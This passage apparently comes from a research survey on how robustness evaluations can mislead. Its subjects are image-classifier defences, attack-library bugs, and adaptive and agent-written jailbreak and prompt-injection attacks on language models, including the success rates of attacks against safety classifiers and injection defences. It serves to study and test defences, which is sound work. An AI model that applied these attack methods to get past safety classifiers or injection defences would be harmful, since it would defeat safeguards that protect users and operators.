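| Defence | Original attack | AutoAttack variant, cross-entropy | AutoAttack variant, DLR | Repaired attack |
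|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector-based defence | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Network with a rejection class | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Defensive distillation makes a network's scores extreme, a problem the DLR loss was designed to avoid. AutoAttack's cross-entropy variant failed for this reason, as the original attack had, and left robust accuracy at 99%, while the DLR variant reduced it to 0%.

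The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. A tiny change to the image can affect which outputs are kept, so the gradient is very noisy. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 random points, kept the best image and ran longer. Some warning signs remained, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

A small coding choice in the original attack had protected the detector-based defence. The attack moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient, instead of using only the gradient's sign as is usual. If a pixel's gradient is 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, 50 steps move that pixel by just 0.0005, far less than the 0.031 allowed. Using the sign, the pixel would reach that limit in four steps.

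The earlier attack on the diversity ensemble took only ten steps of 0.003 each, so it could change the input by at most 0.030, just short of the 0.031 budget. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell to zero.

With 100 images per model, a difference of two or three points means little, but the large drops can't be chance. These drops are better evidence about the original attacks than about the exact strength of the defences. Pintor and colleagues tested only one of the detectors in the detector-based defence, and they combined JPEG compression with another defence that produces misleading gradients. They also give two different budgets for the distillation test, 0.3 and 0.5. If the budget was 0.5, an attacker could turn any image grey, so the drop to 1% would be weak evidence about distillation. The original 95% would then be even clearer evidence that the original attack failed, because nearly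 all of those images had adversarial examples within the budget.

The checks raised no warnings on two networks that the researchers believed had been tested soundly: an undefended one with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the thresholds for noise and early stopping using the same group of networks, so the results don't show how often the checks would raise false alarms on other networks.

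That uncertainty matters for Pintor and colleagues' most surprising finding. They ran the two AutoAttack variants on six newer defences, five of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. Robust accuracy was between 47% and 90%, but on each defence the attacks failed on some images even with no limit on how much they could change the image. They concluded that all six published evaluations were unreliable. These failures are a good reason to try other attacks, but the researchers did not produce one that lowered the scores.

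RobustBench has a simpler check, which flags a model if the gradient-free Square Attack finds more errors than the gradient attacks do. Gradients give an attacker extra information, so doing worse with them suggests that the gradients are misleading. The k-winners-take-all network would be flagged, since Square Attack beat every gradient attack on it in the AutoAttack study.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes two later examples of misleading gradients. TRADES, a well-known adversarial training method, can produce them under certain training settings. Another defence, diffusion purification, uses an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. Its apparent robustness collapsed when researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly.

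Talluri's tool screens classifiers for misleading gradients before running attacks that need a lot of computation. Talluri reports that the screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure leaves out the cases the screen missed, which matter more to someone checking whether a high robustness score is real.

Formal verifiers need checking too, because their proofs depend on correct software. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that researchers used to find bugs in three established verifiers.

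### Errors in widely used libraries

The PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image it tried instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues found this error in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. In their re-tests, it affected 23% of images for the k-winners-take-all defence and 33% for random image transformations. They recommended re-testing every defence evaluated with this code.

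It is unclear which of the four libraries have since corrected the error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still called keeping the best image an improvement over many existing libraries, but didn't name them. A tester can avoid the problem in any version by recording and checking every image the attack submits to the classifier.

AutoAttack had a related problem. If it found no adversarial example for an image, it returned the original. This doesn't affect the count of images that withstand the attack. But if the tester replays the results on a second model, those images contain no attack, so the second model looks more robust than it is.

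Default settings can matter as much as bugs. PGD in Torchattacks takes ten steps by default, the same number that produced the misleading 48% for the diversity ensemble. The Torchattacks steps are larger, but ten may still be too few for a difficult defence, and a tester can only find out by running more.

### Scoring an attack against the best one known

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. A wrapper around each network counts forward passes, which produce scores, and backward passes, which produce gradients, and stops the attack after 2,000 passes in total. A limit on steps would be less fair, because some attacks use many more passes per step than others.

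AttackBench scores an attack by how quickly robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. Let ρ be the network's accuracy without an attack, and let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces it to zero. A is the area under the curve of robust accuracy between budgets of 0 and ε₀, so a stronger attack gives a smaller A. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ throughout, which gives an area of ρε₀. The optimality score is

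(ρε₀ − A_tested) / (ρε₀ − A_best).

Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so a useless attack would have an area of 0.09. If the best attack has an area of 0.03 and the tested one has an area of 0.06, the score is

(0.09 − 0.06) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 0.5.

The tested attack achieves half the reduction that the best attack does. AttackBench then averages each attack's scores across the networks, so an attack can't rank first by doing well on just one.

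The "best attack" in this formula is a composite. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. The true minimum is unknown and could be smaller. If a new attack reduced the best area in the example from 0.03 to 0.02, the old attack's score would fall from 0.5 to about 0.43, although its code had not changed. A score near 1 therefore means that an attack is close to the best known results. A weakness shared by every attack in the collection won't show up in the score.

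Two programs with the same name can be very different tests. The original code for AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, while ART's version scored 26%. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points and the original starts from one. AttackBench has to repeat this attack at different budgets to find the smallest change that works. ART's extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before it could try smaller budgets.

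ART's low score is partly due to the limit on passes. Extra random starts normally make an attack more thorough, so a tester with more computing time, or with only one budget to test, might not see this weakness. But the score does reflect how ART performs with default settings and limited computing time.

The original code for an attack isn't always the best version. In one case on ImageNet, it scored 36.2% under the ℓ2 norm and 39.1% under the ℓ∞ norm, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR. A paper that reports only the attack's name therefore leaves out information readers need to judge the result.

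AttackBench also measures how often each attack succeeds with no limit on the size of the change. The rate should be 100%, for the same reason as in Pintor and colleagues' check for stuck attacks, but one attack in Foolbox succeeded only 38% of the time on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm. Cinà and colleagues also found several programming errors, including some that caused crashes on certain inputs. Unlike a crash, an attack that runs to the end but performs badly gives the user no warning that something is wrong.

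AttackBench can overstate how well a library performs in ordinary use. Its wrapper keeps the best image from each run, even if the library's own code would return the last one. A library with that error can therefore score well in AttackBench and still miss adversarial examples when someone uses it without the wrapper.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

Even a well-written standard attack may miss a weakness that an attacker who has studied the defence would find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

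Two of the defences were meant to keep the model focused on the user's request, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them. Nasr and colleagues then used a search that repeatedly rewrote its attacks based on earlier results, and these succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. An online contest with more than 500 participants also produced 265 and 178 successful attacks against the two.

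Nasr and colleagues argue that fixed collections of prompts give misleading results because developers can block those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Running a general attack program with little computing power can also mislead, because the program doesn't take account of the defence. The researchers' own attacks used familiar methods (gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human testers), but they put more effort into each attack and picked the method they thought most likely to work against each defence.

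Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system. This makes the results strong evidence that the original tests were too weak. The results don't show how easily an ordinary attacker could do the same, because the researchers deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also kept each defence's original test procedure where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences against each other.

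Simple programs had long been better than people at finding adversarial examples for image classifiers, although people still had to adapt the programs to unusual defences. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that expert humans still routinely beat the automated attacks. If a reliable test needs an expert for every new defence, few defences will be tested reliably.

### Agents that write the attack

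In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do the expert's job of breaking defences for image classifiers. They collected 51 defence implementations from published research code and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a fixed limit. The researchers counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value.

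Success on the simplified defences was a poor guide to success on the research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the research code, broke 11 of the 51 defences there (21%) and 54% of the simplified ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but did worse on the research code, where Carlini and colleagues give its success rate as 13% in one place and 17% in another.

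The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the first stage on 20 of the 51 defences. It got the other 31 running in a suitable form and obtained gradients for 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13 and its full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When an agent faced misleading gradients at the last stage, it never found the right repair.

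Those models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have become much better at programming since. The 21% is a useful baseline for measuring progress, but it is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

*Claudini* (2026) gave newer agents a different task, which was to invent better attack algorithms for language models whose weights the attacker has. An agent could read the code and results of more than 30 existing methods. It wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and studied the result, repeating this cycle about 100 times.

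One target was an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing method succeeded 48% of the time, while the best methods from two separate runs by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 75% and 80%. The researchers chose the best method from each run by its success on those same 40 requests, which probably makes the figures a little too high. They chose the best existing method the same way, but from a smaller group.

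A second experiment provides stronger evidence that the new algorithms were better in general. The agents developed them on three small models, only to make the models produce random sequences of tokens. The researchers then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning.

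The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. They did much worse when they started with only one existing method and internet access, and most of their progress came from combining and adjusting known techniques. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing new defences. That is reasonable when the tester has the model's weights and a good library of attacks, but the experiments don't cover testing through prompts and replies alone.

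*AutoDojo* (2026) works in that more limited setting, using a language model to rewrite prompt injections for a particular defence with a small number of queries. Of the ten defences tested, five had kept the success rate of existing attacks close to zero on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo found successful attacks against all of these five except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. Attacks also worked considerably better when the user's request was vague, so the choice of user tasks can change how secure a defence appears.

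AutoDojo was much less effective on another model. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence, tested it on an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found only a limited improvement over the original attacks. The paper left the result out of its main tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defence to be informative. An automated adaptive attack can therefore be weak too, and reporting only its low success rate could make a defence look stronger than it is, which adaptive testing is meant to prevent.

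Attacks that people adapt by hand have the same limitation. In *AgentDyn* (2026), researchers wrote prompt injections to suit each scenario and tested them on recent models. These succeeded 5.6% of the time on GPT-5.1, compared with 5.0% for a standard attack, and 3.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.9%. The researchers concluded that attacks were lagging behind defences and that finding strong attacks on the leading models was still an open problem.

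GPT-Red's results on GPT-5.1, published five months later, support that reading. The tasks and attacker access differed, but its fake chain-of-thought attacks exposed a serious weakness that the hand-written attacks in *AgentDyn* had missed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 3.0% could still reflect either a robust model or a weak attack.

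## Do published rates hold when someone else runs the same test?

Even a sound attack can give a different success rate when someone else runs it on the same named model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) lists three common obstacles to repeating a jailbreak test: researchers withhold their prompts, keep their code private, or test a hosted model that its owner keeps changing. Even without these obstacles, the rate may differ because of different settings or chance.

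### AI agents rebuild 30 attacks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks and compared the new success rates with those in the papers. The agents could read the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. A rebuild took 28 minutes on average and went as follows:

1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and any code, then writes a specification with the exact prompts, settings and stopping rules.
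2. A coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) turns the specification into a module for a shared library and fixes it until it runs.
3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the module with the specification line by line, without running it, and returns it to the coder if anything is missing or different. The number of rounds is limited.
4. The system runs the module on the target model and requests from the paper, with the same judge where possible, and subtracts the published rate from the new one.

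Fang and colleagues didn't run the original programs because, according to their conference slides, each has its own software requirements, prompts, judge and log format, which makes the results hard to compare. Their experiment therefore tests whether other people can recreate an attack from what its inventors published, not whether the original program still produces the published rate.

The rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones on average, but individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. The average makes the match look closer than it was because positive and negative differences cancel out.

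The mean absolute difference, which ignores the sign, better measures how far a typical rebuild was from the published rate. Fang and colleagues report it as 5.7 points, but they miscalculated three of the differences, and the corrected mean is 5.9. Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, six missed by 5 to 10 points, and six missed by more than 10.

Grouping their results shows two patterns that the overall average hides.

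| Group of attacks | Number | Mean difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | +0.3 |
| Published rate of 90% or more | 15 | −3.2 |
| Published rate below 90% | 15 | +3.7 |
| Rebuilt with the original code | 22 | +2.0 |
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 8 | −4.5 |

Attacks with very high published rates tended to score lower when retested. Chance would produce some of this drop, because a published rate of 97% is more likely to come from a lucky run than an unlucky one. A rate near 100% also has little room to rise. These effects may partly explain the lower scores for attacks rebuilt without the original code, since six of those eight had published rates of at least 90%.

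### Selection, judges and repairs

Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two common sets of harmful requests. They took one result from each paper, usually for the newest GPT model in the main table. They mention more than 200 catalogued attacks in their slides, but don't explain how they chose these 30 or say how many rebuilds failed. If they dropped attacks that the agents couldn't get to work, the published comparison would look better than the agents' real record.

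For three attacks, people judged the replies in the original tests, while Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o. The new rates differed from the published ones by −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 percentage points. A small difference here is weak evidence that the published rate holds, because a more lenient judge could offset a less effective copy of the attack.

The clearest source of upward bias is an extra repair step. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the rate published in its paper, another agent looked for the cause and patched the code. The system then repeated the test and kept the new version unless the gap had grown. This happened for six attacks, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Across all 30 attacks, the repairs raised the average by about 1.7 points, so without them the average gap would have been about −1.5 points.

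Investigating low scores makes sense because programming mistakes usually weaken an attack, but no attack got a similar check for scoring too high. The largest difference, +20 points, was for SATA-MLM, which hides the harmful words of a request and has the model fill them in. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to stronger retries and more consistent hiding of the main keyword. The agents had therefore improved the attack, so the higher rate doesn't confirm the published one.

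Fang and colleagues also compared the code of four rebuilt attacks with the original programs on eight criteria, such as prompts, control flow and search budget, and all four passed. One of them, ReNeLLM, still had a rate 13.5 points above the published figure, so a rebuild can follow the original closely and give a noticeably different result.

### What papers leave out

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code to measure how much it helps. The average success rate was 66.5% when they worked from the papers alone and 86.3% when they also used the code. The papers reported an average of 77.0%. Using the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points for GTA, an attack based on game-theory scenarios, and by 5.3 points for EquaCode, which relies mainly on a fixed template.

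These figures probably overstate the usual benefit of having the code. Fang and colleagues chose these five attacks partly because the attacks had some of the largest gains over their published rates when agents used the code in the main experiment. Still, a difference of almost 50 points for GTA is hard to explain by selection. Someone who rebuilt that attack from the paper alone could easily conclude that the published 100% was false.

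The result also depends on which model plans the rebuilding. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner with another model, Kimi K2.5, the success rate of the rebuilt GTA fell from 100% to 46%. The rate was 94% with no planner, so a bad specification did more harm than having none.

Papers often omit details that seem too minor to mention. Nguyen and colleagues found one in an earlier write-up of their own study. StrongREJECT rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and converts the ratings to a score between 0 and 1:

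(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8.

The earlier write-up left out this conversion. A reply rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it fails a test that requires more than 0.5. A reader who instead divided the sum of the ratings by 10 would get 0.6 and count the same reply as a success.

The success rate also depends on how testers count failed calls, a rule that is easy to miss. *Jailbreak Foundry* leaves a request out of the rate if the call to the model still fails after several retries. If an attack succeeds on 72 of 100 requests and ten calls fail, leaving out the failed calls gives a rate of 80%, while counting them as unsuccessful attacks gives 72%.

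Re-running published code can reproduce its mistakes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested an attack that was meant to send up to 100 varied versions of each request. In one part of the study, which used a fixed template to disguise requests as code, the program sent the same prompt every time. The stored outputs didn't reveal the problem, but the researchers found it later by counting the distinct prompts. The figures for that part were still valid as success rates for a single try, but not for an attacker who varies the prompt. Anyone who had re-run the faulty code would probably have got the same misleading result. The researchers fixed the program and repeated all the experiments.

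Even the same researchers can get very different rates for their own attack. All six developers of PAIR, which refines a prompt over several rounds, also worked on JailbreakBench. Their original paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), reports a 50% success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the JailbreakBench requests. *JailbreakBench* reports 71% on GPT-3.5 and 34% on GPT-4. A stricter judge can't easily explain both changes, because one rate rose and the other fell. The two papers may have tested different versions of the models.

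### How much can a rate vary by chance?

If a tester measures a success rate p on n requests, the 95% interval for the true rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a rate of 80% measured on 50 requests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 points either way. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 100 requests the margin is about 8 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes almost 700 requests.

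The formula treats the requests as a random sample of all those the tester cares about. A program that always gives the same answer to the same request would produce exactly 80% again on the same 50 requests, but its rate on 50 new ones could be quite different.

The formula doesn't work when an attack never succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, the tester can calculate how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. If each try independently succeeds 3% of the time, the chance of no success in 100 tries is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate near 3%. With 0 out of 50, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

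Sample sizes vary a lot between studies. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests and JailbreakBench has 100. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) used 566 test items to attack Laya, a model that chooses between listed options. One group of injected instructions succeeded on 59.3% of the items that the model normally answered correctly (95% interval 55.5% to 63.0%).

Fang and colleagues don't state how many requests they used for each rebuilt attack. More than half of the new rates are even whole-number percentages, as any rate from 50 requests must be. But others, such as 78.1%, can't come from 50 or 100 requests.

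If every published and rebuilt rate came from its own sample of 50 requests, only the 20-point difference for SATA-MLM would be statistically significant at the 95% level. One such result among 30 comparisons isn't surprising. The experiment would be consistent with nearly perfect reproduction, but it could have missed real differences of 10 points or more. If the original tests were larger, or both tests used the same requests, chance would explain less of the disagreement.

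### Random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the sequence of random choices a program makes. Changing it can change which prompts an attack tries, even if the target model and every other setting stay the same.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran one automated attack on an undefended model with three seeds to check whether the same requests succeeded each time. For each pair of runs, the researchers calculated φ, the correlation between the two lists of successes and failures. It is 1 if the same requests succeed in both runs and 0 if the overlap is what chance would produce. The average was 0.62. When the judge scored identical replies twice, the average was 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the attack, not the judge.

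A φ of 0.62 allows many individual results to change while the total stays the same. If both runs succeed on half of 100 requests, the share with different outcomes is

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.62) = 0.19.

So 19 requests would succeed in one run and fail in the other, although both runs would report 50%. A developer who fixed only the vulnerabilities found in one run would miss some that the other run found.

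The same correlation shows how much a rate can change when a tester repeats an attack on the same requests. The 95% range for the difference between two runs is roughly

±1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)(1 − φ) / n).

With a success rate of 80%, 50 requests and a φ of 0.62, this range is about 10 points either way. If the second run used 50 new requests, φ would be 0 and the range would be about 16 points either way. Using the same requests makes two runs easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the attack's own randomness.

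A test can look more reproducible than it is if the seed affects only part of it. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports results over three seeds on 159 requests. For the gradient-guided attack GCG on Llama 2 7B, one judge gave an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of zero, and a GPT-4 judge gave 32.3% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The seeds probably changed only the scoring, because these figures come from a check on the judges and three complete reruns of GCG would be unlikely to give exactly the same rate. The small variation is therefore weak evidence that the attack itself is stable.

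The target model also has a training seed, so two networks trained on the same data with the same program can end up with different weights, and an attack may work better on one than on the other. Khan and P planned to use a second training seed to judge how much of the difference between models was noise, but their abstract lists this among the runs they didn't carry out. Their interval of 55.5% to 63.0% reflects only variation in which items were in the test, so the result for a retrained copy of the model could fall outside it.

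### When a hosted model changes

Testers who download a model's weights can run exactly the same network years later, but a company that hosts a model can change it or add a filter without changing the model's name.

Chao and colleagues reported in 2024 that an attack's success rate fell sharply after they published it. They had used GCG to find adversarial strings on Vicuna, an open model, and replayed them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attack succeeded on 47% of the 100 requests for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4. When they tested the GPT models again on 5 June 2024, after publishing the strings, the success rate was only about 5%, probably because of safety patches. GPT-4 had started at 4%, so the fall must have been on GPT-3.5, and a drop of about 42 points is far too large to be chance.

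Chao and colleagues name dated versions of both models in their description of the benchmark. If they used the same versions in June, recording the version was not enough to make the test repeatable. The benchmark's leaderboard also records the date of each test and whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service.

A low success rate doesn't by itself show that a company has patched its model. A popular jailbreak template called AIM succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had blocked it. They may be right, but the template also failed on every request to Llama 2, whose published weights hadn't changed.

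Some attacks on hosted models still succeed about as often as first reported. PAIR and DeepInception, both from 2023, had published success rates on GPT-4 of 62.0% and 41.6%, as listed by Fang and colleagues. The rebuilt versions reached 64.0% and 42.0% years later. PAIR writes new prompts for each target, which makes it hard to block by recognising old ones. DeepInception kept working even though it uses a fixed template that would be easy to recognise.

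The judge can change as well. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as their judge partly because anyone can keep a copy of its weights. GPT-4 agreed with human labels about as often, but OpenAI could change it, and it could give different answers to the same input even with a fixed seed. Running an open model through a hosting company instead of locally changed the attack success rate by only 1 to 3 points at most.

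### Repeating a flawed test

Tests of image classifiers avoid many of these problems because researchers often publish the weights, and the judge only has to compare labels. However, most well-known re-tests of image defences, including Croce and Hein's, used a stronger attack than the original, so they don't show whether the original attacks would give the same figures if rerun.

Carlini came closer to a strict repetition by running DeepSec's faulty one-step attack repeatedly. The average success rate was within about two points of the published one, well inside the normal variation between runs. These runs reproduced the published rate but did not expose the error in the attack, and a correct version succeeded about twice as often.

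## Do findings carry over between architectures in vision and other non-language models?

An attack's success rate may be reproducible but apply to only one network. Testers can re-run the attack on each new architecture to learn how widely the method works. They can also take an input made for one network and try it unchanged on another, to learn what an attacker can do without access to the target.

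### Similar success rates, different effort

In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) re-ran one black-box attack on seven image classifiers. The attack paints thin coloured rectangles, which look like scratches, on a photograph. It tries 25 random strokes at a time and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the original label. Once the strokes cover an average of about 2% of each image in the batch, it stops adding strokes and tries to replace existing ones with better ones. It gives up after 10,000 queries.

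| Classifier | Type | Success (%) | Average queries | Average for successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 100.0 | 176 | 176 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 100.0 | 180 | 180 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 99.8 | 592 | about 570 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 99.6 | 653 | about 620 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 98.4 | 780 | about 630 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 98.4 | 796 | about 650 |
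| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 95.2 | 1,131 | about 680 |

The success rates on DenseNet, ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT are all between 98.4% and 100%, but the average number of queries ranges from 180 to 780. The four networks look equally vulnerable if the attacker can make 10,000 queries, but DenseNet is much easier to attack than the others if a service blocks users after a few hundred.

Gupta and colleagues count each failed attack as 10,000 queries, so a few failures can raise the average considerably. On Swin, the 1.6% of images that resisted the attack account for 160 of the average 780 queries. The last column excludes failed attacks, and the remaining differences don't separate convolutional networks from transformers. The attack fools VGG and DenseNet quickly, but it needs about as many queries for ConvNeXt and ResNet as for the transformers.

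Training can matter as much as architecture. The attack needed an average of only 381 and 243 queries against two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, compared with 796 against the ordinary version. Adversarial training had prepared the two models for small changes spread over the whole image, but gave them no protection against strokes.

Which model is more robust can also depend on the attacker's goal. ViT-B/16 resisted attacks slightly more often than ResNet-50 when any wrong label counted as success. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, it succeeded on 70.8% of images for ViT-B/16 and 43.0% for ResNet-50.

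### Four designs for a nuclear simulation

The seven classifiers differed in training as well as architecture. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) kept the training the same and studied neural operators, which are networks that learn to predict the result of a physics simulation. Each network received 102 numbers describing a heat exchanger of a kind relevant to nuclear reactors: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flow at 100 points along a wall. It used these to predict pressure and velocity throughout the exchanger.

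The researchers trained four architectures on the same 1,236 simulations with the same settings, and all four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on normal inputs. The attack could change a few of the 102 inputs, but only to values within one standard deviation of the training average. It used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes and repeatedly combines the better ones. An attack succeeded if it moved the prediction by more than a chosen percentage. The table gives success rates in percent on 310 test cases.

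| Design | 20% error, 1 input | 20%, 3 inputs | 20%, 10 inputs | 30% error, 1 input | 30%, 3 inputs | 30%, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 55.8 | 67.4 | 91.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 36.1 |
| NOMAD | 54.2 | 80.9 | 100 | 8.6 | 22.6 | 62.3 |
| S-DeepONet | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.6 |

Of the four designs, POD-DeepONet is the most vulnerable when the attacker can change one input and the least vulnerable when the attacker can change ten. When the attacker could change three inputs, the attack succeeded on every case for all four designs at a 10% error threshold, so a tester who used only that threshold would have seen no difference between them.

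Roy and colleagues explain the pattern by how each design spreads its sensitivity over the inputs. Let sᵢ be the size of the change in the output when input i changes slightly. The effective number of sensitive inputs is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

This measure equals 1 if only one input matters and n if all n inputs matter equally. POD-DeepONet scored about 1, S-DeepONet about 4, and the other two about 32. An attacker who can change one input can therefore exploit almost all of POD-DeepONet's sensitivity, and changing more inputs adds little. POD-DeepONet also builds its predictions from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how large its errors can get. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it from only four designs on one problem.

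The choice of attack also changed the ranking. With ten inputs and a 30% threshold, PGD succeeded on 82% of cases for NOMAD but on no more than 44% for S-DeepONet, while differential evolution succeeded on every S-DeepONet case. A tester who used only PGD would have picked the wrong design as the weakest.

Repeating the attack with five random seeds changed success rates little, with a standard deviation of at most 2.8 points. This check covers randomness in the attack but not in training.

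### Training data or model size?

Most comparisons use networks that others have trained, which makes it hard to separate the causes of robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They applied fixed alterations, such as colour shifts, geometric masks, pasted objects and changes of artistic style, rather than optimising an attack for each model.

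Models with ten times as much training data had an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower on average. But the models with more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the formula became

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

The estimated effect of ten times as much training data fell from 3.2 points to 0.46. From the smallest training set to the largest, the first estimate predicts a drop of about 13 points and the second a drop of 2. Most of the apparent benefit of more data was therefore associated with model size.

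The second estimate doesn't cleanly isolate cause and effect either, because the models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality. DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the same trends hold for gradient attacks.

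### Why an altered input can fool a second network

An attacker who can't reach the target's weights can make adversarial examples on a substitute. Suppose the substitute's gradient at an image is g_s and the target's is g_t, with an angle θ between them. The attacker moves the image a short distance ε in the direction of g_s. The target's loss then rises by about

ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ.

The attack works as well as a white-box attack when the gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1) and has almost no effect on the target when they are at right angles (cos θ = 0). When cos θ is 0.25, the attacker needs a step four times as long to match the white-box attack.

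*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested this account on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. When two models' gradients were more closely aligned, the changes that fooled them were more similar, and transferred attacks came closer to being as effective as white-box attacks.

Gradients line up partly because networks trained on similar pictures learn some of the same features, such as edges and textures. An attack that distorts a shared feature can fool both networks, but one that exploits a quirk of the substitute may not affect the target. Different training can prevent this alignment. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) trained networks to mix the internal representations of different classes. Gradient attacks still worked on each network, but the gradients no longer lined up between networks, and attacks transferred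 less easily.

Attacks also transfer better when the substitute's loss is smooth. A network's loss can have many small bumps that other networks don't share, and a gradient taken at one point partly follows those bumps. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) smoothed them out by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which brought it closer to the target's gradient. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) found that a substitute trained to agree with other models had a flatter loss and produced attacks that transferred better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks also transferred better from substitutes with adversarial training, including between convolutional networks and transformers.

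Alignment alone can't explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever network is the substitute. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks made on the convolutional network Inception-v3 succeeded much less often against the transformer ViT-B/16 than attacks in the other direction. The smoothness of the substitute and the size of the target's gradient could both produce such a difference.

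### Transfer within and between architectures

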